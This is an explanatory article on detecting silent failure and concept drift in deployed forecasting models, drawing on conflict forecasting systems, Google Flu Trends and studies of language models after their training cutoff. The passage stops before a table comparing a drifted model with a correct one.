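# Silent failure and concept drift in deployed forecasting models: how they are detected, and what detection cannot show

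## How a forecasting model is built, put to use and scored

A forecasting model is a program that uses data available today to make a prediction about a later date, such as next week's rainfall or the chance that a country will enter armed conflict within a year. Developers fit the model to past cases and then run it on new ones, often for years. In that time, conditions can change so much from those in the training data that the forecasts get worse while still looking normal. Statisticians call this change drift. A lasting loss of forecast quality that sets off no error message or routine check is a silent failure, and drift detection is the set of statistical methods for catching it.

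Armed conflict is a hard case for those methods because outbreaks are rare, records of them arrive late and researchers keep revising them, and one large war can dominate any average. It is also a convenient case because several teams publish forecasts every month, and anyone can compare them with what happened.

### The records and the systems

A conflict model needs a record of past violence to learn from and to be scored against. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, separately counts deaths from fighting that involves at least one state ("state-based" conflict), fighting between non-state armed groups, and attacks on civilians. According to Hegre (2023), a state-based conflict must involve two parties fighting over government or territory and cause at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. UCDP issues provisional "candidate" data every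 month and a final version once a year. The 25-death rule applies only to the final version, according to VIEWS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) uses UCDP data for its yearly survey, *Conflict trends*.

ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), a non-profit in Wisconsin, counts battles, riots, crackdowns and other violent events. Some 150 researchers around the world log them, according to The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*. ACLED includes battles in which nobody dies, which add nothing to UCDP's count. ACLED makes its own forecasts from its data, and ForecastBench, a non-profit that tests general-purpose forecasting models, also uses the data.

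Three forecasting systems build on these records.

PRIO and Uppsala University run the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which forecasts monthly deaths in state-based conflict up to 36 months ahead. It covers every country, plus grid cells about 55 kilometres across in Africa and the Middle East. It also gives the probability that a country will pass 25 deaths in a given month. PRIO (2025) published central estimates for 2026 of 28,300 deaths in Ukraine and 4,300 in Sudan. The UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted the system.

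A group of economists created the website conflictforecast.org, which offers policymakers and researchers free monthly forecasts for more than 170 countries. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes these forecasts, which predict, 3 and 12 months ahead, whether violence will break out and how intense it will be. A finer-grained version, covering about 65,000 grid cells, grew out of a project for the British foreign ministry.

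ACLED's own system, the Conflict Alert System (CAST), forecasts how many battles, explosions and attacks on civilians will occur in each of the next six four-week periods, by province and by country, and ACLED updates it weekly (*CAST methodology*). UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use it.

Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme's crisis-risk unit told The Economist that his team finds three public models, including CAST and VIEWS, useful only where fighting is already under way. He said they all appear unreliable for predicting the start of a new conflict.

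### From past months to a fitted model

One forecast from conflictforecast.org estimated the risk, as of the end of August 2023, that a country then at peace would see armed conflict within twelve months.

The developers must first define the outcome, or label, which is what the forecast is about and is not known until later. Here it is a month with at least 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants, which means at least 20 deaths in a country of 40 million. The horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, here up to twelve months. The model gives one probability for the whole window, without specifying which month.

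Features are the quantities the model uses to make a forecast. *Introducing a Global Dataset on Conflict Forecasts and News Topics* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), the working-paper version, lists them. One group describes the country's history of violence: the months since the last battle death, since the last armed conflict and since the last civil war, and deaths per head over the past 6, 12, 60 and 120 months. Another group measures how much of the country's news coverage falls under each of 15 topics, which a topic model derives from more than six million articles by grouping words that tend to occur together. An article's weight falls by a fifth every month, to about a quarter of its original value after half a year. The remaining feature is population.

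The result is a table with a row for every country and month since January 1989. Each row holds the features as they stood in that month and, where enough time has passed, the outcome over the following year. The developers fit a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, to this table. Each tree sorts rows by a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone has died in battle in the past ten months. The software builds each tree from a different random part of the data, and the forecast combines the outputs of all the trees.

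In August 2023, twelve-month outcomes were known only for rows from August 2022 or earlier, so the most recent case the model could learn from was already a year old on the day of the forecast.

### Testing on later years

A flexible model can reproduce its training cases almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Developers therefore hold back part of the data, fit the model to the rest, and test it on the part they held back. With conflict data, the held-out part should cover a later period than the training data, because neighbouring months of the same war look so alike that a random split would put near-copies of the test cases into the training set.

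The developers' page *TimePartitioning* describes how VIEWS divides its data into three consecutive periods: one to fit the models, one to tune their settings and decide how much weight each model gets, and one to test them. Conflictforecast.org uses a rolling test instead. Its developers go back to January 2010, fit the model using only what a user could have known then, and make a forecast. They then move forward one month and repeat the process, continuing to 2023.

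The model that uses both violence and news did well at ranking countries on this test. Mueller and colleagues measure ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case that ended in conflict received a higher forecast than one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5. The model reached 0.92 to 0.93 for armed conflict twelve months ahead, and 0.84 to 0.86 for what the developers call hard onsets, those after more than five years of peace. The second figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because hard onsets are so rare. If a user sets the warning threshold low enough to catch one in five hard onsets, about four in five warnings will be false.

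The developers chose the model's settings based on its performance from 2010 to 2014, so the first years of the test are not entirely unseen data. The site opened only in July 2021, so everything before then is a careful reconstruction of what the forecasts would have been.

### Deployment and the wait for outcomes

Deployment means running the fitted model on new data and giving people the results. In the first week of each month, conflictforecast.org publishes a forecast that uses only news. It publishes a fuller version after the 20th, when the UCDP figures usually arrive.

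Forecasting systems differ in how often they refit their models. conflictforecast.org uses a rolling procedure that refits its model every month. VIEWS feeds new data into its models every month but refits them once a year, after UCDP's final release. If the dates in VIEWS's FAQ are right, its forecasts from data up to August 2023 therefore came from models trained on outcomes no later than December 2021, and those forecasts extended to August 2026.

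The label delay is the time between making a forecast and having a usable record of the outcome. It equals the forecast horizon plus the time taken to record the outcome. For CAST's nearest four-week period, the delay can be little more than a month. For a twelve-month forecast from conflictforecast.org, it is at least a year. The VIEWS forecasts of January 2025 extend to December 2027, so the last of them cannot get even a provisional score until early 2028.

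### Scoring a forecast

A loss is a number that expresses how wrong a forecast was. For probabilities the usual choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose the forecast was 30%:

- Conflict follows: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49
- No conflict follows: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09

Lower scores are better, and a model's score is the average over all its forecasts. The score of a single forecast is very little evidence of whether that forecast was sound. Conflict should follow three in ten forecasts of 30%, and those three will score badly even if they were sound.

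If the true chance of conflict is *q*, the expected Brier score of a forecast *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is the forecaster's error. It vanishes when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters have a reason to report honest probabilities. The second term remains even for a perfect forecaster and grows as *q* rises towards one half, so average loss can go up because the world has become less predictable, without any fault in the model.

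Scores also need a baseline for comparison. One comes from the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs overall. In conflict data it is low. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, report that 87% of country-months and 99% of grid-cell months have no recorded deaths. Someone who forecasts a 13% chance of deaths for every country in every month gets a Brier score of about 0.113 at that base rate. A model adds something only if its Brier score is lower than that.

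The 13% forecaster is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. When a calibrated model gives a 30% chance of conflict, conflict should follow about 30% of the time. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, as the example shows, so a useful model must also tell dangerous places from safe ones.

For forecasts of counts, such as the number of deaths in a month, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far the whole forecast distribution lies from the actual number. Lower is again better. In an example from Hegre and colleagues, a forecast gives a 90% probability to zero deaths and 10% to 101 deaths. It scores 1.01 if nobody dies and 81.81 if 101 people do. When a forecast gives all the probability to a single number, the CRPS is the absolute difference between that number and the actual one.

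### What a held-out test assumes

A good score on held-out years is a reason to trust next year's forecasts only if next year resembles the test years. The wars can differ, but the mix of situations the model is applied to and the relation between features and outcomes must be similar. Developers can rarely check these conditions in advance, and conflict data give some reason to doubt that they will hold.

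For their forecasting competition, Hegre and colleagues scored several deliberately simple benchmarks on each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to October of the year before. These are the CRPS values for three of them at country level:

| Forecast for every month of the year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero deaths everywhere | 24.1 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 87.3 | 121.0 | 53.5 |
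| The country's last known month, repeated | 20.2 | 9.5 | 23.7 | 85.6 | 131.0 | 679.0 |
| The country's last twelve months, as a distribution | 14.5 | 9.2 | 21.3 | 76.9 | 124.0 | 50.4 |

None of the three benchmarks has a fitted relation that could go stale, so the swings in their losses come from changes in the world. The first row is the average number of deaths per country and month, which rose fivefold between 2019 and 2022. The third benchmark is the best of the three over the whole period, but its loss in 2022 was more than thirteen times its loss in 2019, and in 2022 it did slightly worse than forecasting zero everywhere. A team that had tested it on 2018 and 2019 would have misjudged the size of its future errors and whether it would beat a forecast of zero. Actual deaths averaged about 54 in 2023, so the 679 in the second row can only come from forecasts that were far too high. The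 benchmark carried the many deaths of one October forward into a calmer year.

What a test shows therefore depends a good deal on the years chosen. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) compares a newer forecasting method with VIEWS on the twelve months from August 2024 to July 2025, when 57,166 people died in the fighting in Ukraine alone. Success on that test is evidence that a method works when there are several large wars, but weaker evidence that it would work in a quieter period.

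Mueller and colleagues are more optimistic. Their yearly AUC figures hold steady from 2010 on, through the Arab Spring and a pandemic that disrupted news coverage, and they infer that performance should stay constant or even improve. This is evidence for the assumption only as far as ranking goes, because the AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. If conflict became three times as common everywhere and the model kept issuing its old probabilities, the riskiest countries could still rank highest and the AUC might not change, even though every probability would be too low.

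## Silent failure: why a degraded model can look healthy

A silent failure is a lasting loss of forecast quality, relative to the model's past performance on similar cases, that none of the checks in place detects. For example, a model fails silently if its probabilities all become too low while its ranking score and everything else its operators monitor stay steady.

Under the last condition, whether a failure is silent depends on both the model and its monitoring, so one team may miss a fault that another would see at once. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, formally defines a failure as hidden when every measurement the operators take looks as it would if the system were working. Bajaj also separates failures that go unseen because nobody set up a check on an available signal from failures that no available signal can reveal. Adding a missing check is usually easy, but getting a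 missing signal means collecting new data or waiting for outcomes.

After a silent failure, a forecasting system still produces a full table of probabilities, on time and in the usual format. People notice a crash because the output is missing. If the software behind conflictforecast.org stopped halfway through a monthly run, for example, there would be no forecast to publish.

Bad luck is harder to rule out. Suppose a calibrated model gives each of ten unrelated countries a 30% chance of conflict. In about 5% of such batches, six or more of the countries will have one, and the average Brier score will be at least 0.33 instead of the expected 0.21. Nothing is wrong with that model, and its next batch should score normally. But persistent bad scores don't rule out bad luck, because in conflict data bad luck can persist too. If a model issues a forecast every month for the following twelve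 months, a war that nobody could have foreseen falls inside the window of twelve successive forecasts, so that one war can make a whole year of scores look bad.

Establishing a silent failure requires showing that a model once beat a sensible baseline on a given kind of case and no longer does. If Scognamillo is right that public models are unreliable for the start of new conflicts, they may have had that weakness from the beginning, in which case it is not a silent failure.

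### How the loss stays out of sight

A degraded model can look healthy, often because the outcomes needed to score its forecasts have not arrived. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this wait a "blind period" and puts it at days to months in fraud detection and credit scoring. Online shops that predict which customers will leave may wait a year to find out, according to *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024). With a twelve-month conflict forecast, the wait also depends on the kind of error. A missed outbreak is known in the month it happens, but a false alarm is certain only after the whole year has passed without an outbreak. A model that has begun to warn too often can therefore look sound for longer than one that has begun to warn too little. Operators who watch a twelve-month average of completed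 scores wait longer still, because eighteen months after a change, only half the forecasts in that average were made after it.

Even after outcomes arrive, average accuracy can hide missed events. Suppose a system covers 190 countries, and new conflicts break out in two of them in a given month. If it misses both and raises no false alarms, it is still right for 188 countries, or 98.9%. Predicting "no new conflict" for every country would get the same score, and a perfect system would score only 1.1 percentage points higher. A system that used to catch one of the two outbreaks and now catches neither drops from 99.5% to 98.9%. A system that has stopped warning also raises fewer false alarms, and one fewer would be enough to cancel that drop.

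Scoring the outbreaks separately removes the dilution, but it leaves two cases a month, too few to tell whether the model has become worse or a poor score is due to chance. Average errors in death counts instead depend mostly on the largest wars, so a model could become much worse at forecasting every small conflict with little effect on the average.

Operators cannot tell from a model's probabilities alone that it has degraded. A model might give a country a 30% probability of conflict because about three in ten similar countries in its training data went on to have one. If the relation changes so that six in ten now do, the model still gives 30%, because the country's features look the same as before. Some monitoring tools estimate a model's current performance from its probabilities, assuming they are calibrated. In this example, such a tool would estimate a Brier score of 0.21 when the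 true expected score had worsened to 0.33. Solozobov points out that this method is circular, and that its estimates typically become too favourable when the learned relation changes, which is when operators most need them to be right.

Gaps in the input data can do similar damage. Suppose a feed of battle deaths breaks down for one country and the software fills the gap with zeros. Zero deaths in six months is an ordinary value, so a random forest still produces a forecast, but the forecast moves towards those of peaceful countries. Filling the gap with a long-run average is less drastic, but it still replaces the current month's value with a typical one. Fighting can also cut communications and drive reporters out, so gaps don't occur at random, and a zero may replace the death count for the worst month of a war. A daily count of filled-in values would expose the problem.

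People also stop checking. When a system has been right for years, its users have little reason to keep comparing it with anything else, and those who could have judged its output move to other jobs. Leest and colleagues draw on interviews with engineers who maintain deployed models. The engineers on call often had no part in building the model, and staff turnover and thin documentation add to the problem. One engineer also complained of "alert fatigue".

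Bajaj gives the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system as an extreme case of misplaced trust. Auditors accepted its figures as true, and the Post Office wrongly prosecuted more than 700 people who ran its branches. Horizon was a bookkeeping system, not a forecasting model, and may have been faulty from the start, so the case illustrates misplaced trust but not how a model degrades.

It is hard to say how common silent failures are. Bajaj, an independent researcher, classed 53% of 36 public incidents involving AI systems as silent. That figure is one person's reading of a small sample, which can include only failures that somebody eventually found.

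### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes that share from its own reporting network. According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, Google's estimates came out only one to two weeks before the CDC's figures. Anyone could check an estimate within two weeks, so a delay in outcome data cannot explain what happened.

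*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes two failures in Google's flu model. Google's engineers built the first version by searching 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some terms will match by coincidence, and the engineers had to remove terms about high-school basketball, which rise and fall with winter as flu does. In 2009 the model missed the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season. The model had probably been unable to detect out-of-season flu from the start, rather than losing that ability over time.

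Google revised the model that year, and the revised version's failure was harder to notice. It overshot by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season. In February 2013 *Nature* reported that its estimates were more than double the CDC's. Lazer and colleagues found that it had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013, so it had been overestimating for about 18 months before the *Nature* report. Errors in neighbouring weeks resemble each other, so 108 weeks amount to far fewer than 108 independent tests, but bad luck is still a poor explanation for two years of estimates that were nearly all too high.

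A very simple forecast did better. Lazer and colleagues projected the CDC's own figures forward from about two weeks earlier, with an allowance for the time of year:

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Older CDC figures plus season | 0.311 |
| Both, corrected for Google's recent errors | 0.232 |

Even three-week-old CDC data beat Google's estimate. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, so apparently the searches still contained useful information about flu and the problem was how the model converted them into estimates of illness.

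Lazer and colleagues suspect that changes to Google's search engine caused the errors. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes could produce more flu-related searches for the same amount of flu. A media panic, the more popular explanation, would hardly have lasted two years, and the model had withstood earlier panics. The evidence for the search-engine explanation is circumstantial because Google never published the model's 45 search terms. Lazer and colleagues could show only that searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold closely tracked the model's errors.

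*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* calls the service's reputation as a monument to hubris "probably misplaced", partly because the best-known criticism followed an unusual season with much larger errors than before. That is a fair objection to treating the doubling as a typical error, but it does not explain the long run of overestimates, which began a year before that season. Google ended the service in 2015 without giving reasons.

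### How often models get worse with age

Google Flu Trends is a single case, and it is famous because it went wrong. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) looks for decline across many models. It defines a model's age as the time since the model was last trained on data that was current at the time. By this measure, the VIEWS models, which are refitted yearly, can be up to a year old.

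The study paired four standard methods (a linear model, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network) with 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, the researchers trained a model on the year of data before a random date and tested it again at a random later date. They then divided the later mean squared error by the error at training time, so a ratio of 2 means that the error had doubled. They left out datasets with abrupt jumps and used only models that started well, explaining 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome.

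Quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 pairs. The paper sets no threshold for a decline, so that figure may include many slight ones. Some models got worse gradually. One neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate throughout. In other pairs, the median error hardly changed but the spread of errors widened, so a team watching the median would have missed that the worst forecasts were getting worse.

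A fitted model is a fixed formula, so its expected error can grow only if the cases change or the same cases turn out differently. Vela and colleagues' conclusion that ageing is a phenomenon of its own, which drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain, therefore seems too strong. Their experiment supports the narrower and more useful claim that changes too small to notice in a plot of the data can make one model badly inaccurate while leaving another unaffected. The 91% figure does not apply to conflict forecasting, where outcomes are far rarer and the series do jump.

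### Language models after their training cutoff

A language model's training text ends at a date called the training cutoff. If developers don't update the model after that, questions about later events can test whether its forecasts get worse as it ages.

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) introduced a test called Daily Oracle. Language models wrote questions from each day's articles at five American news outlets, and eight models from 2024 or earlier answered 31,510 of these questions, covering January 2020 to December 2024. Over that period, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. Refusals to answer counted as errors, which pulled two models below the guessing rate on true-or-false questions.

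If age were the main cause, accuracy should fall faster after a model's cutoff than before it. These are the average year-on-year changes in accuracy, in percent, for the five models with known cutoffs:

| Model and cutoff | True/false, before | True/false, after | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, April 2024 | −4.77 | −12.41 | −6.26 | −11.78 |
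| GPT-4, April 2023 | −5.83 | −1.96 | −4.23 | −18.54 |
| GPT-3.5, September 2021 | −4.33 | −3.43 | +0.14 | −0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B, March 2023 | −1.95 | −6.50 | −2.21 | −1.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B, July 2024 | −1.41 | −3.68 | −4.46 | −4.07 |

Accuracy falls more steeply after the cutoff in six of the ten comparisons, which is weaker support than the overall decline suggests. Accuracy was also falling before the cutoff, when the answers could have been in the training text. Dai and colleagues attribute this earlier decline to thin coverage of recent events. They also noticed that all the models began to decline faster around September 2021, whatever their cutoffs, and suggest this is because training collections contain more text from before that date. The same pattern would appear if the questions became harder around then.

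*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) uses human forecasters to check whether later questions were harder. Forecasters on Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.232 on questions from before the models' cutoffs and 0.243 on later ones, so the two sets were about equally hard. The models' score worsened from 0.11 to 0.24. GPT-5.1's score jumped at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's jumped at its cutoff in January 2025.

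Most of that jump reflects a change of task rather than ageing. Before the cutoff the models had answers to draw on, and after it they had to forecast, which they did about as well as the human forecasters. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that such leaks of later information make many published results hard to trust. A team that tested a model on questions from before its cutoff and then deployed it would see its performance drop sharply and might blame drift, although the model never had the forecasting skill the test suggested.

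Evidence that a model itself has aged has to come from testing models of different ages on the same material. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares models trained on text from different years. The models best predicted text written close to their training year. Their predictions got steadily worse as the gap grew, and worsened faster on later text than on earlier text. These results concern predicting words, not events.

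*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to forecasting. The researchers trained six open models further on web pages from after each model's cutoff, then gave the old and new versions the same Daily Oracle questions. On questions from after the cutoff, scores rose by an average of 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of the six models improved, and the gap between versions widened for more recent questions. Because some of the new pages may have reported the events in the questions, the researchers added questions from articles published after all the new training text. The average gain on those was 0.028. Scores on questions from before the cutoff also rose, by 0.027, so some of the benefit may come from additional training of any kind rather than fresher knowledge.

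Giving a model recent news costs less than retraining it, but only partly helps. When Dai and colleagues gave models five relevant articles from before each event, accuracy generally improved if the articles were recent enough, but it still declined over time. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles older than its cutoff than with none. Most models' accuracy declined somewhat even when they could read the article containing the answer, although it then approached 90%. Dai and colleagues infer that the models' internal picture of the world is out of date. That is plausible, but a gradual change in the questions could again have contributed.

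Later studies are just as mixed on whether news helps:

- *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) followed forecasts as events unfolded. The average Brier score of 12 models stayed near 0.769 without tools and improved from 0.670 to 0.606 with dated search. (These questions can have more than two answers, so scores run higher than for yes-or-no forecasts.) The prediction market improved from 0.597 to 0.438, more than twice as much.
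- *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found no consistent benefit from giving models all the news since a question opened, compared with only the latest item. Some of the larger models it tested more often moved their forecasts in the wrong direction, judged against human forecasters.
- *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news improved some forecasts and spoiled others, for instance when a model fixed on a rumour.

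Gains may look larger in tests than they would in use. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) points out that limiting a search engine by date does not exclude later information, because publishers update old articles and later events can affect how results are ranked.

### When the world becomes easier to predict

Suppose 170 of 190 countries are so clearly at peace or at war that a model always gets them right, and the other 20 could go either way. The model gets 16 of those 20 right, for a total of 186. Some years later, only eight countries could go either way, and the model gets four of them right. The total is again 186, so accuracy is still 97.9%.

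A user who only counts wrong forecasts is no worse off, because the model made four errors in each period. But this is a silent failure by the definition above, because the model's accuracy on comparable cases fell from 80% to 50%. Comparing the model with a baseline shows the decline. Tossing a coin for the uncertain countries would have produced about ten errors in the first period, compared with the model's four, but only about four in the second, the same as the model.

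*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gives an example of something like the easier world. It tested six language models, without any news, on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. All six had better Brier scores on questions settled from 30 June 2025 onwards than on questions settled before 2025. The four Claude models are a poor test, since three have listed cutoffs after June 2025 and may have known some of the later answers. But the two Qwen2.5 models have a cutoff of about October 2023, before either set of questions. The smaller model's score improved from 0.264 to 0.234 and the larger model's from 0.231 to 0.210.

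Neither Qwen model had learned anything in between, so the later questions must have been easier for them. The raw scores cannot show whether the models also degraded. The smaller model had little forecasting skill to lose, since on the later questions it did worse than the 0.216 it would have scored by predicting the base rate every time.

A shrinking lead over a baseline does not prove failure either. If the world's wars settle into long stalemates, repeating last month's situation becomes an almost perfect forecast, and even a sound model has little room to beat it. A stricter test compares the deployed model with a copy refitted to recent data, scoring both on the same new cases. If the copy does clearly better, the deployed model is out of date. But when only two new conflicts break out a month, the copy may do no better simply because it was refitted on so few recent outbreaks.

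## What can change: inputs, base rates, relations and data pipelines

If a refitted copy clearly beats the deployed model, something has changed since the developers fitted the original, but the comparison does not show what. The developers need to know the cause to decide whether to retrain an outdated model or repair a broken data feed.

An invented model with a single feature is enough to show the main possibilities. The feature is whether protests are under way at the start of the month. In protest months the model forecasts a 30% chance of violence, and in calm months 2%. One month in five is a protest month. The model is calibrated, so the months divide up like this:

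| | Violence | No violence | All months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 6.0% | 14.0% | 20% |
| Calm | 1.6% | 78.4% | 80% |
| Total | 7.6% | 92.4% | 100% |

If the forecasts have no error, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.21 for a protest month and 0.0196 for a calm one. Weighting these scores by how often each kind of month occurs gives the model an expected score of 0.058.

### Two ways to split the table

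The four inner cells are the joint distribution of the feature X and the outcome Y, written P(X, Y). Drift is any change in them. Each cell is the share of months with a given feature value, multiplied by the chance of the outcome given that value:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X)

For protest months with violence, this is 20% × 30% = 6%. Either factor can change:

- In an input shift, P(X) changes and P(Y given X) stays the same. Protests might spread to half of all months while each protest month remains as dangerous as before. The forecasts of 2% and 30% are still right.
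- In concept drift, P(Y given X) changes. Violence might now follow in only 5% of protest months, which makes the forecast of 30% six times too high.

Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) write in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* that the two often happen together. The difference also matters for detection. In the concept-drift example, protests still occur in 20% of months, so the inputs look normal. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that nobody can detect drift without outcomes unless it changes the distribution of the inputs, P(X).

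The columns of the table give another split:

P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X given Y)

P(Y) is the base rate, 7.6%. P(X given Y) is how often protests accompany each outcome. They occur in 79% of violent months and 15% of other months. In a label shift, the base rate changes while P(X given Y) stays the same. Suppose the base rate rises to 16%. Protest months with violence and protest months without it then each make up about 13% of all months, so the chance of violence in a protest month is now about 50%. In months without protests, it is 4.5%. The model's forecasts are now too low for both kinds of month, because the label shift has also caused concept drift. Every label shift does this unless the features almost completely determine the outcome.

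A label shift multiplies the odds of violence by the same factor everywhere, here about 2.3, so the AUC does not change. Anyone who knows the new base rate can easily correct the model, but cannot tell from the base rate alone which kind of drift has occurred. The base rate also rises to 16% in the input-shift example, where protests spread to half of all months, but the model needs no correction there. If nothing else has changed, the share of protest months would distinguish the two cases, since it is 50% after the input shift and about 25% after the label shift.

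A pure label shift is most plausible where the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. An epidemic makes the disease more common, but each patient may have the same symptoms as before. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) note in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that this assumption can fail even in medicine, because mutations and partly effective vaccines also change the symptoms. In conflict, protests and violence can provoke each other, and a food crisis can cause both, so there is little reason to expect P(X given Y) to stay constant.

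The literature uses overlapping and inconsistent names for these changes. Bayram and colleagues list "virtual drift" and "sampling shift" as names for input shift; "real concept drift", "concept shift" and "conditional shift" for concept drift; and "prior-probability shift" for a change in the base rate. "Covariate shift" sometimes means input shift and sometimes any change in P(X). *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) uses "prior probability shift" for a change in P(Y given X) and "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution.

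Concept drift can occur without any change in how the world works if the model lacks a relevant feature. Suppose the government used to send troops to half of all protests, and violence followed 55% of the protests that met troops and 5% of the rest, or 30% overall. If the government stops sending troops, the rate for protest months drops to 5%, even though the rates with and without troops haven't changed. If the model had a feature for troops, the same event would be an input shift, and a model that had learned both rates would handle it. Bayram and colleagues call such unrecorded conditions "hidden context".

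### Faults in the data pipeline

A data pipeline is the chain of programs that turns raw records into features. A fault in the pipeline changes the recorded feature without any change in the world. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate source of change by distinguishing the true value X from the recorded value. The relation between them, P(recorded X given X), can shift while P(X) and P(Y given X) stay the same.

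Their example is a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If users lose interest, their recorded listening falls and more of them leave. Recorded listening also falls if a program fails to match some users to their listening records and fills in zeros, but those users are no more likely to leave than before. The inputs can look the same in both cases.

In the protest example, suppose a news feed misses half of the protest months and the software records them as calm. The share of months recorded as having protests falls from 20% to 10%, which looks like an input shift. Violence now follows 5.1% of the months recorded as calm, up from 2%, which looks like concept drift. The expected Brier score worsens from 0.058 to 0.066. Repairing the feed would recover all of that loss, but refitting the model to the faulty records would recover only about a ninth of it, because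 missed protests and real calm are recorded identically.

Leest and colleagues describe six common faults. A single field or a whole table can go missing. A daily summary can fail to refresh, or a live feed can lag. A lookup table can change, so that the same raw record produces a different feature, or a new software version can change several features at once. Engineers can log something that reveals each fault, such as the age of the summary or the share of records that failed to match.

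Misjudging the source of a change can be worse than ignoring the change. In one test on real subscriber data with simulated shifts, the researchers estimated a model's current F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) by reweighting old cases to resemble the new inputs, which assumes an input shift. The estimate was off by 0.01 when users' behaviour had changed, but by 0.16 when the matching had failed. In the second case, assuming no change would have given an error of only 0.09.

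The study leaves out faults in the record of outcomes, on the grounds that they affect only how well operators can measure performance. But conflict models use past deaths as features, so if UCDP changed how it counts deaths, both the inputs and the scores would change.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift also differs in how it unfolds. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes each drift by its start, its end and the time between them, which it calls the width. Sudden drift has a width of zero. For example, a coup might change overnight how soldiers respond to crowds. In gradual drift, old and new conditions coexist for a while as the new ones become more common, such as when one province after another adopts new rules for policing protests. Many researchers distinguish this from incremental drift, in which conditions pass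 through intermediate stages.

Gradual and incremental change are often indistinguishable in conflict data. Halfway through a gradual change, half of the protest months might still carry a 30% chance of violence and the other half 5%. Halfway through an incremental one, every protest month might carry a 17.5% chance. A record that shows only whether violence occurred will contain the same share of violent months either way. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) calls any list of drift types "just an empirical guideline", which seems right. Even "sudden" depends on the time scale, and Webb and colleagues let the user choose the cut-off.

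In recurring drift, earlier conditions come back. If protests turn violent mainly before elections, a model without an election feature will become outdated and then accurate again with each cycle, so discarding it would be a mistake. Adding the election calendar as a feature would remove the drift. Webb and colleagues point out that drift is predictable when something about the cycle is fixed, such as its length. Drift caused by a stock-market crash can't be predicted this way.

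Webb and colleagues use "blip" for a very short period of different conditions, such as a one-day online sale. A system that adjusts to a blip may lose accuracy if it fails to switch back afterwards. Some definitions therefore count new conditions as drift only if they last, but an operator one month into a change cannot know whether it will last.

### Why the raw score misleads

Drift is almost constant, and most of it doesn't matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that operators should look only for harmful shifts, because an alarm for every change in the data wastes people's time. They call a shift harmful if it raises the model's expected loss above its original level by more than a chosen tolerance, and benign otherwise. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses essentially the same test.

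The idea of ignoring harmless drift is sound, but the protest example shows that a rise in loss is a poor way to identify the harmful kind. The table compares the model with a correct model, one that knows the current chance of violence in protest months and in calm months:

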